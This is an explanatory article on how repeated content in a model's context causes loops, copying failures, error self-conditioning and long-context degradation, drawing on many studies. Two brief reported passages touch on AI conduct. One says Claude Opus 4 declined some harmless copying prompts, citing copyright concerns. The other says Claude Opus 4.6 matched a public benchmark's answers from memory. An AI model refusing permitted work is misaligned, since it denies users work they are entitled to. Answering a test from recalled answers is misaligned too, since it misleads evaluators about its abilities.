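# How contexts filled with repeated content destabilize language model outputs

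## What a repeated context is, and what it must be told apart from

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. The context window is all the text the model can read at once, including what it has written itself. This text is usually varied, but it can fill with repeated content when a user pastes the same complaint ten times, a chatbot opens every reply with the same apology, or an agent (a model that acts through software tools) keeps sending a command that has already failed.

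Contexts filled with repeated content can lead a model to loop, copy old mistakes, ignore earlier instructions or switch to unrelated text. Sometimes they have no effect, and in some experiments the answers improve. The outcome depends partly on what repeats and partly on separate factors that tend to accompany repetition, such as a very long context.

### How a model produces text

Most current language models are versions of the transformer, a network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. It generates text autoregressively. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software around it picks one token, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in for the next round. A reply of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y_1,\dots,y_n$,

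$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

A language model predicts each token from the context, which after the first prediction includes tokens it has generated. If it happens to generate a phrase twice, that repetition influences every later prediction and can start a repetition loop, in which the same span of text repeats over and over.

The step that picks the token has its own name, decoding. The network's raw output is one score $z_i$ per token, and a softmax (exponentiate every score, then divide by the total) turns the scores into probabilities:

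$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at temperature $T=1$, lowering $T$ to 0.5 changes them to about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. Sampling draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Greedy decoding, which corresponds to temperature 0, always takes the most probable token, so identical contexts give identical outputs.

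Within each round, information has to travel from earlier tokens to the position where the model predicts the next one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe each token's representation as a residual stream: a vector that starts as the token's embedding (a learned list of numbers) and to which every layer adds its result. Attention heads, the parts that connect positions, read from one token's stream and write to another's. For the token at position $i$, a head computes a query vector $q_i$, and for every token $j$ up to $i$ a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The dot product of query and key is a score for how well the two match. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the head takes the weighted average of the values:

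$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j.$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. A final matrix projects $o_i$ back to the residual stream. The restriction to $j\le i$ is the causal mask, which prevents a token from drawing on later tokens.

Since the weights sum to one, more weight on one token leaves less for the others. If an instruction token's score is 3 higher than that of each of $n$ identical filler tokens, its weight is $e^3/(e^3+n)$, which is 67 per cent with ten copies, 17 per cent with a hundred and 2 per cent with a thousand. Real heads are more complicated, because scores depend on position as well as content, many heads put a large share of attention on the first token whatever it is (an attention sink), and a head can learn a gap far wider than 3. Still, the arithmetic is a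 reason to expect that the number of copies has some effect.

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by examples in the context, with no change to its weights. For example, a model given three English words with their French translations will translate a fourth. In small transformers with only attention layers, Elhage and colleagues could explain much of this learning by what they named induction heads. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, whether the pattern is good or bad.

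### The forms repetition takes

The smallest unit that can repeat is a single token. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) studies repeated-token divergence, in which a model asked to keep repeating one word fails to do so and produces unrelated text. When whole sentences repeat, the model can instead become unable to stop. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that the more often a sentence already appears in the context, the more probable another copy becomes, an effect called self-reinforcement.

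Repeating a claim can also affect a model, though less visibly. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had four models play a social media user scrolling through five feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in every feed. Each model then rated that statement and three new ones within the same context. Gemma-3-4b rated the repeated statement as truer. Qwen2.5-7B rated it higher on every scale, including interest and importance. Llama-3.1-8B rated it slightly truer but lower on other scales, and GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change. Changing the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 on the three open models made almost no difference. The study compared a statement shown five times only with new statements, so a single exposure might have had as much effect as five.

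User messages repeat when people restate a request or when software restates it for them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) includes two set-ups in which software does this. In "recap", an extra message at the end repeats everything the user has said so far. In "snowball", each new message repeats all the earlier statements before adding a new one, so a six-message conversation contains 21 user statements instead of six, and the first statement appears six times.

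The model's own answers are another source of repeated content, because chat systems keep them in the context by default. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that models given their full earlier replies sometimes rehash them rather than address the current prompt.

Agents add actions and results. The harness, the software that runs an agent's tool calls and builds its context, normally appends both word for word. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes this as

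$$C_{t+1}=C_t\oplus(a_t,o_t),$$

where $C_t$ is the context at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $o_t$ the result that came back (the "observation") and $\oplus$ means appending. If the action fails and the model tries it again, the context gains a second copy of both.

Suppose a user asks a model to schedule a budget review for 3 March, and the harness reprints that request before every step.

| Step | Model's note | Tool call | Result |
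|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The calendar accepts dates in words. | `create_event("Budget review", "3 March")` | Error: invalid date |
| 2 | The calendar accepts dates in words. | `create_event("Budget review", "3 March")` | Error: invalid date |
| 3 | The calendar accepts dates in words. | `create_event("Budget review", "3 March")` | Error: invalid date |
| 4 | The calendar accepts dates in words. | `create_event("Budget review", "3 March")` | Error: invalid date |

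By the end, the context holds four copies each of a user message, a false claim in the model's own words, an action and a result. Real transcripts are often less regular, and some of their repetition occurs without anyone choosing it. For instance, when a Python program crashes, the error report quotes the offending line, which adds another copy of the bad code to the context.

### Four quantities that grow together

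Suppose the agent sends the same call a fifth time. It may do so because the call already appears so often in its context, but three other things have also changed since step 1: the context is longer, it contains four errors instead of none, and nothing new has come in since the first error message. Over those four calls, the duplicated share of the log has risen from zero to a half, then two thirds, then three quarters.

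Any of these could be the cause, and each calls for a different fix: a shorter context, fewer copies, the removal of mistakes, or fresh information. All four quantities rise together over a long run, so watching agents get worse cannot show which one is responsible. An experiment can identify the cause by changing one quantity while holding the others fixed.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, came close to doing this for length. They split short problems into evidence and question and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the evidence and question exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, yet its accuracy fell by 24.2 per cent. Essays can distract, so the team also tried blank spaces, but a long run of spaces is itself one repeated token. A cleaner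 test masked the filler, so that the model attended only to the evidence and question, still separated by the same distance. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list still fell from 97 per cent to 47. On programming problems it lost 50 points with masked filler and 19.4 with visible spaces, which suggests that the repeated spaces did not cause the drop. Both models in the masked test are small and date from 2024, so these figures don't show how large the effect is in current systems.

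Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025), in *Context Rot*, also tried to isolate the effect of length and found that performance fell as inputs grew. However, one of their tasks has models reproduce a series of repeated words. Longer inputs in that task also contain more copies, so it cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of copies.

Duplication without errors can improve accuracy. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) included the entire prompt twice. Across 70 pairings of model and benchmark, accuracy rose significantly in 47 and fell significantly in none. The causal mask may explain the gain, because tokens in the first copy cannot attend to anything after them, while tokens in the second copy can attend to the whole prompt. Padding the original prompt with full stops to the same length removed the gain, so the extra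 length alone does not explain it. The effect depends on what is copied, though, since *Asking Again and Again* (2024) reports that repeating just the question neither improved nor worsened answers on three question-answering datasets.

The effect of earlier errors is harder to isolate, because in a natural run errors accumulate as the context lengthens. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated the two by writing the model's earlier answers themselves. In their task, each turn names a word, and the model looks up the word's number in a list and adds it to a running total. They measured accuracy at turn 100 while varying the share of wrong answers in the earlier turns. The context length stayed the same, and every turn named a new word. They scored only the latest addition, taking the previous total as given, so an earlier mistake in the total did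 not automatically make later answers wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even in very large models that were nearly perfect after an error-free history. This is self-conditioning, the tendency to make more errors when the context contains the model's own earlier ones. The Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show it.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10 to 20 per cent across 11 models. The control is weaker here because failed attempts also make the prompt longer, and the added length could explain the drop. But the new errors resembled the old ones in structure, which there is no reason to expect from length alone.

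When a context contains an error, the wrong text is present and something marks it as wrong. Gumaan separated the effects of these two facts in small models by pairing the same failed call with either its error message or a neutral acknowledgement that didn't indicate whether the call had failed. The presence of the call's text accounted for 83 per cent of the rise in the log-probability of writing the call again. If the same holds in the calendar case, the model repeats `create_event("Budget review", "3 March")` mostly because the context contains four copies of it, and any failure to understand "invalid date" contributes little.

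Repetition must also be told apart from the absence of new information. A test in *VL-ICL Bench* (2024), a set of tasks for models that take images as well as text, supplied the same worked example several times. The copies helped when the model had to attach a name to a kind of image, but did not help consistently on other tasks, probably because a task such as inferring an unknown arithmetic operation needs varied examples. An agent can also repeat itself with no copies in its context. If the harness deletes the failed calendar call and lets the model retry, the context is identical to what it was before step 1, and greedy decoding will produce the same call.

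Experiments that change several things at once can still be useful to people building chat systems. When Huang and colleagues replaced each earlier reply in real conversations with a one-sentence summary, the new answers were often as good as those written with the full history, or better, and the context was roughly an eighth as long. But this doesn't show what caused the result, because a summary is shorter than the reply, repeats less of its wording and may drop its mistakes.

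Copying from the context is often correct. Programs reuse variable names, items in a list share a form, and a quotation must match its source. In the calendar example, the correct call is `create_event("Budget review", "2027-03-03")`, which keeps the failed call's function name and title and changes only the date. A conversation that Huang and colleagues reproduce shows that useful and harmful copying can be hard to tell apart. A user who had code for UMAP, a method for drawing complex data as a flat map, asked for code for a rival method, t-SNE, instead. The model carried over a distance measure called Jaccard from its earlier code, and the new program had a bug. Without the earlier reply in its context, the model wrote the t-SNE code correctly.

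## Experiments with repeated text in the prompt

*Context Rot*, a report by Hong and colleagues that covers 18 models in all, includes a test of copying repeated words. Each prompt contains a long run of one word with a single odd word inside it, such as `apples` among many copies of `apple`, and an instruction to "output the exact same text". Only one output is correct, so any departure from it is easy to measure. Hong and colleagues got the idea from reading transcripts of a coding agent, which repeated the same mistakes and lost track of earlier information as its runs went on.

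### One odd word among thousands

The runs had twelve lengths, from 25 words to 10,000. The team tried the one different word in every position in runs of up to 100 words, and in roughly a hundred evenly spaced positions in longer runs, which gave 1,090 prompts for each pair of words. Some of the seven pairs differ by one letter or a capital (`golden` and `Golden`), and others have nothing in common (`orange` and `run`). The temperature was 0. Reasoning models got the smallest thinking budget available, and each model could write up to twice as many tokens as its prompt contained, unless its output limit was lower. The team left out OpenAI's o3, whose thinking budget can't be fixed, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, because a content filter stopped 60 per cent of its answers.

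The score is a normalized Levenshtein distance. The Levenshtein distance $d(s,t)$ between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The usual way to normalize it is to divide by the length of the longer string, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a perfect copy a score of 1:

$$\text{score}(s,t)=1-\frac{d(s,t)}{\max(|s|,|t|)}.$$

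Suppose the prompt is `apple apple apples apple`, which has 24 characters with spaces, and the model writes `apple` four times. Deleting one character turns the prompt into the output, so the score is $1-1/24$, or about 0.96. In a run of 1,000 words, the same mistake lowers the score by less than 0.0002. A model that gets the odd word right but writes twice the correct length scores about 0.5. The score therefore mostly measures whether a model stopped in the right place, and Hong and colleagues reported the position of the odd word and the word count separately.

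Every model scored lower as the runs got longer. Models often kept writing the common word until they reached the output limit, but some stopped early. GPT-4 Turbo wrote too much in runs of 50 to 250 words, close to the right amount at 500, and too little beyond that. Models were most likely to put the odd word in the right place when it was near the start, especially in long runs. That makes sense if models struggle to keep count, since a model that has to write `apples` third only has to keep track of the two words before it.

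Claude Opus 4 did not attempt the task in 2.89 per cent of cases, GPT-4.1 in 2.55 per cent and Qwen3-8B in 4.21 per cent. Opus 4 sometimes objected that the request might be testing whether it would reproduce copyrighted material, and sometimes that the odd word was a mistake in the original. The scores and curves exclude these cases.

Some outputs had little to do with the prompt. At 500 to 750 words, the Gemini models typically began to produce words that weren't in the input. In a 10,000-word run of `orange`, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced what looks like the web address of a news story about sheriff's deputies in Orange County, California. Qwen3-8B began to produce random text at around 5,000 words. In one case it wrote that it was going to take a break and maybe go to the beach, then repeated that passage over and over. Yona and colleagues trace this kind of divergence to attention sinks.

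Hong and colleagues propose no mechanism, and their design could not have isolated one, because the output grows along with the input and the number of copies. Chroma, which published the report, sells retrieval software that selects relevant passages to keep prompts short, so it benefits if customers believe that long contexts work badly. The outputs are hard to dispute, though, and the team released its code. They also note that the results describe the models of July 2025 and that more training may well make performance steadier.

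### Newer models, with the length held fixed

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, ran a similar test on later models and added the missing control. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 had to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 lower-case letters. Some strings were random, some consisted of single-letter blocks averaging about 100 characters, and some repeated one letter throughout. Strings of the same length therefore differed only in their amount of repetition. However, the repeated strings probably contained fewer tokens, because tokenizers merge common runs of letters. OpenAI's tokenizer, for example, encodes 300 copies of `b` as 75 tokens.

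The models copied random strings almost flawlessly but sometimes failed badly on repeated ones. When asked for 300 copies of `b`, Qwen3.5 returned 79,984 characters. The output limit was 20,000 tokens, or 80,000 characters at four letters per token, so the model probably never stopped on its own. It also returned an empty output for 69 of the 250 single-letter strings and 43 of the 250 strings made of blocks, but never for a random string.

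Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, varied the degree of repetition more finely. They repeated a block of 4 to 10 tokens until the string was 1,000 tokens long, then flipped tokens at random to break up the pattern. At every block length, three frontier models produced an exact copy less often when more blocks stayed intact. The team also tested a more practical task, converting a list of simulated measurements into a Python list. Much of the data was repetitive because it came from periodic waves. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all failed on a substantial share of inputs that fitted easily into their context windows.

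Both teams attribute the failures to how transformers copy. One method is to match content, as induction heads do. The model finds its last few characters in the source and copies what follows them. If those characters are `xqz` and the source is random, only one place is likely to match. If they are `bbb` and the source is all `b`, every place matches. This does no harm for most of the copy, because the next character should be `b` whichever match the model uses. The method fails at the end, where the model should stop but almost every match is still followed by another `b`.

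The model can instead copy by position, finding the 200th source token when it needs to write the 200th token of the copy. This is hard because the distance between a source token and its copy depends on the length of the string. When Wen and colleagues trained a small transformer to copy, its attention mixed the two methods. Some heads attended to the markers around the string, which help establish position, and others matched local content.

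Training models to copy text does not reliably prevent these failures. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on copying, but it still failed. Guo and colleagues trained six-layer models from scratch on strings of up to 2,000 letters, most of them repetitive. With rotary position encoding, the method most leading models use to represent word order, these models copied 97 per cent of random strings near the maximum length, 81 per cent of strings made of blocks and 26 per cent of single-letter strings. The single-letter result varied widely between training runs. But a model with only two layers copied all three kinds perfectly up to 2,000 letters when its attention heads passed on each token's distance from a marker at the start of the string. Transformers can therefore copy repeated strings, and the weakness lies at least partly in how current ones represent position.

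### When a second copy helps

In copying tests, the task is to reproduce the repeated text. Repeating a question or an instruction can help, as Leviathan and colleagues found when they gave models the whole prompt twice.

Their NameIndex test shows why. The prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. Because the question comes after the names, the causal mask keeps the model from using it when representing the 25th name, so the model has to recover that name's position afterwards. If the prompt appears twice, every name in the second list follows a complete copy of the question, and the model can mark the 25th name as the answer while still processing the list. A second copy raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.33 per cent to 97.33 per cent. Three copies often did much better than two on NameIndex and on a similar test that asks which name stands between two others.

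Results on multiple-choice questions support the same explanation. When the answer options come first, the model processes them without the question as context, and a second copy helped more with this order than with the question first. Leviathan and colleagues counted any difference with a p-value under 0.1 as a win or a loss, which is a loose threshold for 70 comparisons. However, they found 47 wins and no losses, and chance alone would produce both.

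The gain nearly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties for repeating the prompt. Leviathan and colleagues expected this because such reasoning often begins by restating part of the prompt, which has much the same effect as a second copy. The seven models they tested date from early 2025 or before, so repeating the prompt probably matters less for systems that reason before every answer.

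Repeating only the question has much less effect. *Asking Again and Again* tested prompts that contained the question one, three or five times, using five models and 500 questions from each of three reading-comprehension datasets. On HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, GPT-4o-mini scored 58, 58 and 59 per cent when given the passages. Llama-3.1 gained the most, rising from 24 to 30 per cent without passages, and DeepSeek-V3 fell from 73 to 69 per cent in a version with paraphrased questions. None of the differences was statistically significant.

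One result in that study fits poorly with the causal-mask explanation. When the question appeared both before and after the passage, the model could process the passage with the question already in context, yet accuracy did not rise. The most likely reason is that a second copy of the question could add little on these tasks. On SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a short passage, the models already scored between 90 and 99 per cent when the question appeared once. Finding such a phrase does not require the model to keep track of 50 positions in a list.

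### Text inserted into a long, simple task

Software often repeats rules or adds reminders throughout a task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tests how this affects a task in which every step is easy. A Qwen3 model keeps a ledger for 400 steps. Each message contains a four-character code, two integers and a random token. The model answers with the number of records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the integers and the token. If the code has already appeared, the model instead writes the count and "DOUBLON", French for duplicate. The model's answers stay in its context, right or wrong.

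Serval scored duplicate recognition, local processing (the code and the sum) and counting separately. Software then inserted a block of text before each message: the rules again, a list of the codes seen so far, or irrelevant prose with made-up codes. Only the latest block stayed in the context, so the context held two copies of the rules when they were repeated, one at the beginning and one just before the current record. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on one of the two machines. The duplicate error rate is the chance of an error at a given step in a run that has not yet had one.

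| Text before each message | Runs | Runs with a counting error | Duplicate errors per step | Wrong code or sum | Prompt tokens at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 0 | 0.39% | 0.77% | 5,861 |
| The rules again | 8 | 6 | 14% | 0.69% | not given |
| Codes seen so far | 20 | 20 | 0.19% | 0.57% | 6,250 |
| Irrelevant text | 20 | 20 | 0.48% | 0.58% | 6,668 |

With nothing inserted, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps on either machine. The running sum in Sinha and colleagues' task broke down over time, but this count is easier because it only goes up by one. Duplicate recognition got worse. On one machine, the error rate rose from 0.19 per cent of steps at risk in the first half of a run to 1.1 per cent in the second, and the other machine showed a similar rise. Codes that returned after 5 or 40 steps caused no more errors late in a run than early. The later errors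 involved codes that returned after 150 or 300 steps, and false alarms. On the first machine, the model mistook a new code for an old one once in 3,860 opportunities before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 after it. After step 200 there were many more old codes to confuse a new one with, but the context was also longer, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

All three blocks broke the counter but had much less effect, if any, on local processing. Length is a poor explanation for the counter's failure. Serval had made the irrelevant text as long as the rules and the list of codes combined, but the shorter list broke the counter much sooner, typically at step 18 rather than step 114. Without any block, the model also counted correctly to step 400, when its context was far longer than at step 100.

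A follow-up replaced the listed codes with ones that never appeared in the ledger, keeping the layout and almost exactly the same number of tokens. Counting failed in 19 of 20 runs with either list. The estimated ratio between the two failure rates was 0.91 (95 per cent interval 0.34 to 2.5). There is no evidence that the relevance of the codes mattered, though a real difference could still exist.

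The counter seems to be weak because the model relies on its previous line for the number. When Serval changed one count in the model's history to a value 10 too high, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and did not correct it. The experiment doesn't show why a block between one line and the next interferes.

A reminder before each message, "last valid counter = N", prevented counting errors. Over 200 steps with the irrelevant text still in place, none of the 20 runs with the reminder had an error, compared with 15 without it and 19 with neutral text of the same length. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. It restored the count for at least five steps in 8 of 15 runs, but 4 of those 8 later went wrong again. The experimenter's software calculated the correct number for every reminder, which is easy for a ledger but much harder for most of what an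 agent has to remember.

Repeating the rules hurt performance, whereas repeating the prompt helped in Leviathan and colleagues' tests. Every run had a duplicate-recognition error within 25 steps, although there were only eight runs on one machine and four on the other. The repeated rules may have done harm because they separated each new record from the series of similar lines that the model had to continue, while the repeated prompt in the earlier tests came before a single answer.

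Larger models recognised duplicates more reliably. After step 173, the error rate per step at risk was 1.3% for the 8B model, 0.16% for the 14B and 0.05% for the 32B. However, the 32B model made a counting error in 2 of 20 runs without inserted text, while the 8B and 14B made none. All three models answered without reasoning first, and nobody has run the ledger on a frontier model.

### Length against content

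The results so far suggest that a context's content matters at least as much as its length. The best evidence that length has a separate effect was a test by Du and colleagues, who masked the filler from the model's attention and still saw large drops in performance. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) disputes what that test measures.

Liu hid one statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", in contexts of up to 32,768 tokens and asked for the code. The statement stayed in the same place while the surrounding text changed. Neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one irrelevant sentence repeated throughout. Competing filler was more statements of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code. Qwen2.5-1.5B was 96 to 99 per cent accurate with the three neutral fillers at 32,768 tokens, so the repeated sentence did little harm. Accuracy fell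 to between 11 and 21 per cent with competing filler at lengths of 8,000 tokens or more.

Masking the neutral filler, however, lowered accuracy to about 50 per cent, below the level when the model could see the filler. Liu attributes the drop to the gap of thousands of empty positions that masking leaves, which models do not encounter in training. If Liu is right, the gap may explain some of the loss that Du and colleagues attributed to length.

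This does not settle the question for reasoning. Liu repeated the masked test on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and two models lost 11 to 18 points with 30,000 masked tokens. The comparison with visible neutral text stops at 4,096 tokens. At that length, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 57.5 per cent with neutral text, 53.9 with masked filler and 59.1 with no filler. Visible blank spaces lowered the score to 36.0, though they had no effect at 2,048 tokens. A long run of one repeated token can evidently reduce accuracy where other filler does not. Du and colleagues also saw losses with ordinary essays as filler, on problems that required more than finding a fact.

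The attention formula helps explain why most filler does no harm. If the target's score is far enough above each filler token's, even thousands of copies take little attention from it. Competing statements look like the target and score close to it, so a few are enough to draw attention away from it. In Liu's 2,048-token contexts, one statement that gave the river a different code typically cut the probability of the right answer to about a quarter of its short-context value, and six or more cut it to about 3 per cent.

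Liu also measured the attention directly, in the eight heads that attended most to the target statement. On average, these heads put 51 to 77 per cent of their attention on it in short contexts, depending on the model, and 17 to 31 per cent among competing statements. Across 126,473 trials on five models, the logarithm of this share accounted for 35 to 58 per cent of the variation in how much the model lost, while the logarithm of the context length accounted for 2 to 8 per cent. This is a correlation, because Liu did not alter the attention to see whether the answers changed. The five models are also small, with at most 3 billion parameters.

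Larger models are also sensitive to competing text. In another part of *Context Rot*, Hong and colleagues hid a fact in a long text and added sentences that resembled it without answering the question. One such sentence lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with the length of the input. For reasons nobody has explained, all 18 models did better when the sentences of the surrounding text were shuffled than when they formed coherent essays.

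If competition causes the damage, the failed calls in the calendar example are a bad kind of repetition, because each one is nearly identical to the correct call and competes with it. Four such errors might do more harm than a thousand identical status messages.

### Long-context results for recent models

The early test of long contexts was the "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model had to find one piece of information in a long text. According to Understanding AI, Greg Kamradt put a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park into a long document in late 2023 and asked models what to do in San Francisco. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 did worse as the document grew. Leading models later scored nearly perfectly on this kind of search, so it is now of little use for evaluating them, and newer tests require reasoning or long sequences of actions.

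One such test is GSM-Infinite, which sets arithmetic problems in long contexts. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) used it at 64,000 tokens to measure how much of the context models copied into their reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 and six other models were less accurate when they copied more. The accuracy of two Qwen3.5 models fell to zero at the highest levels of copying, mostly because they ran out of tokens before answering. Claude Opus 4.5 did not reason for longer when it copied more, but its accuracy still fell. Copying may not be the cause, since a hard problem could lead a model both to copy more and to get the answer wrong.

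Models fail differently in long searches. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four flagship models on three benchmarks. The models gave up or offered wrong answers with little confidence long before their context windows were full, so the size of a window is a poor guide to how much of it a model can use.

Splitting a task over several messages also still lowers accuracy. Philippe Laban, whose team wrote *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, retested models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop shrank from 39 to 33 per cent, and some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks. The user supplies the same information either way, so the amount of information cannot explain the loss.

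These tests all predate the strongest models available in December 2026. Scores for newer models on public benchmarks would also need careful interpretation, because a model may recall the answers. *LCM* (2026), which proposes a way of managing an agent's context, discarded part of its results for Claude Opus 4.6. On a 131,000-token task that required counting questions of a certain type, the model recognised the public dataset behind the test, matched all 3,182 questions to labels from memory, and gave the exact count of 521.

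## Experiments on text that feeds its own repetition

In the copying tests, the experimenters put the repeated text into the prompt. A model can also fill its context with repetition on its own, because each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next. Researchers were studying this in 2019, when language models were usually used to continue a piece of text.

### The most probable text is repetitive

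In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues compared decoding methods by having GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted an output as repetitive if it ended with at least three copies of a phrase. With greedy decoding, 73.66 per cent of outputs were repetitive, compared with 0.28 per cent of human texts. Random sampling lowered the figure to 0.22 per cent, but the text was often incoherent.

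Searching more thoroughly for probable text did not prevent repetition. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and returns the one with the highest overall probability. With 32 candidates, it continued a news story about unicorns in the Andes by writing the Spanish name of the National Autonomous University of Mexico over and over.

A good model generally gives good writing a high probability, but it gives the highest probabilities to repetitive text. Holtzman and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is 1 divided by the typical (geometric mean) probability of a token. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38, or a probability of about 8 per cent per token, while greedy output had a perplexity of 1.50, or about 67 per cent per token. They suspect that human writing is less predictable because people avoid stating the obvious.

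Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) argued in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* that standard training makes the probabilities of repeats and common words too high. A better decoding method leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so they added a training penalty that lowers them.

Holtzman and colleagues found that a language model gave a phrase a higher probability each time it was repeated in the context. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tested, regardless of length, and even for phrases made of random words.

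### Measuring self-reinforcement

*Learning to Break the Loop* turned that observation into a measurement. The team took a sentence, followed it with up to 100 copies of itself, and gave the whole text to a model. The model wrote nothing. The team only recorded the probability it gave to each token in each copy. With "I love oranges", for example, they could compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". For a sentence of $L$ tokens, the average probability in the copy that follows $n$ earlier ones is

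$$\mathrm{TP}_n=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}P(x_{n,l}\mid \text{all text before } x_{n,l}).$$

They also counted the tokens that had become more probable than in the original sentence, and how many of those were the model's top choice. The second count matters for greedy decoding, which always selects the top choice. The test covered 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

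A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90 per cent of tokens in all three sets. As the number of copies grew, the average probability rose almost without interruption until it levelled off. The probability rose faster and levelled off higher for sentences that were more probable at the start. In the appendix of 'Learning to Break the Loop', Xu, Liu and colleagues confirmed this result by dividing the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by their initial probability.

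Together, these findings describe how a loop can start and persist. Greedy decoding selects probable tokens, so it tends to produce the sentences that reinforce themselves most. If one of these sentences occurs twice, a third copy becomes more likely. Probability also rises for repeated random strings, which suggests that the text doesn't need to make sense for this to happen.

Xu and colleagues used artificial copies because real loops often contain stray tokens or small changes that make successive copies hard to compare. In the one real loop they checked, where the model kept writing that a lunar crater "is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands", the probability of "located" also rose.

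All these measurements come from one model with 750 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports the same pattern, but only in a single illustrative example, from a pruned language model (one with some parameters removed so that it takes less computing power to run). As a sentence about a cemetery repeated, the probabilities of its tokens quickly approached their maximum.

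### How long a loop lasts

Suppose that after each copy of a sentence, the model writes another with probability $p$. The chance of exactly $k$ further copies is $p^k(1-p)$, so the expected number is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}k\,p^k(1-p)=\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

That is 1 copy at $p=0.5$, 9 at $p=0.9$ and 99 at $p=0.99$. When $p$ is close to 1, a small increase in it makes a loop far longer. The increase in each token's probability can be even smaller, because $p$ is the product of the token probabilities. For a ten-token sentence, raising every token's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 raises $p$ from about 0.90 to about 0.99.

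The formula treats $p$ as constant, but self-reinforcement raises it with each copy, so a loop that begins at $p=0.5$ should produce more than one further copy on average.

The formula also assumes sampling, which gives the model a chance to leave the loop at every token. Under greedy decoding, the loop continues as long as each token of the next copy is the most probable one, even if its probability is only 40 per cent.

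### Training a model to expect fewer copies

If self-reinforcement drives loops, then reversing it should reduce them. Xu and colleagues tested this with a training method called DITTO. They picked a sentence from the training corpus and repeated it until the text was 1,536 tokens long. The model then trained on this text with a special loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. For token $l$ of copy $n$, the loss is

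$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\bigl(1-\bigl|P(x_{n,l})-\lambda P^{*}(x_{n-1,l})\bigr|\bigr).$$

Here $P$ is the token's probability in the current copy, and $P^*$ is its probability in the previous copy, which training treats as a constant. The loss is smallest when $P=\lambda P^*$. With $\lambda=0.5$, a token with probability 0.4 in one copy should have 0.2 in the next, then 0.1. Half of the training updates used ordinary text so that the model could still repeat a name or set phrase where appropriate.

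With greedy decoding, DITTO cut the share of duplicate four-word sequences from 44.2 to 22.0 per cent and the share of duplicate sentences from 14.5 to 2.85 per cent. Perplexity on human text improved slightly, and human judges preferred DITTO's output to the original model's in 84 per cent of comparisons.

One version of Welleck and colleagues' method cut duplicate four-word sequences further, to 7.6 per cent, but its output often had little to do with the prompt. When Xu and colleagues fed that model repeated sentences, the probability of those sentences still rose with the number of copies, whereas after DITTO training it fell as copies were added. This difference is good evidence that self-reinforcement contributes to loops. It is unlikely to be the only cause, because DITTO's output still had 20 times as many duplicate four-word sequences as human text.

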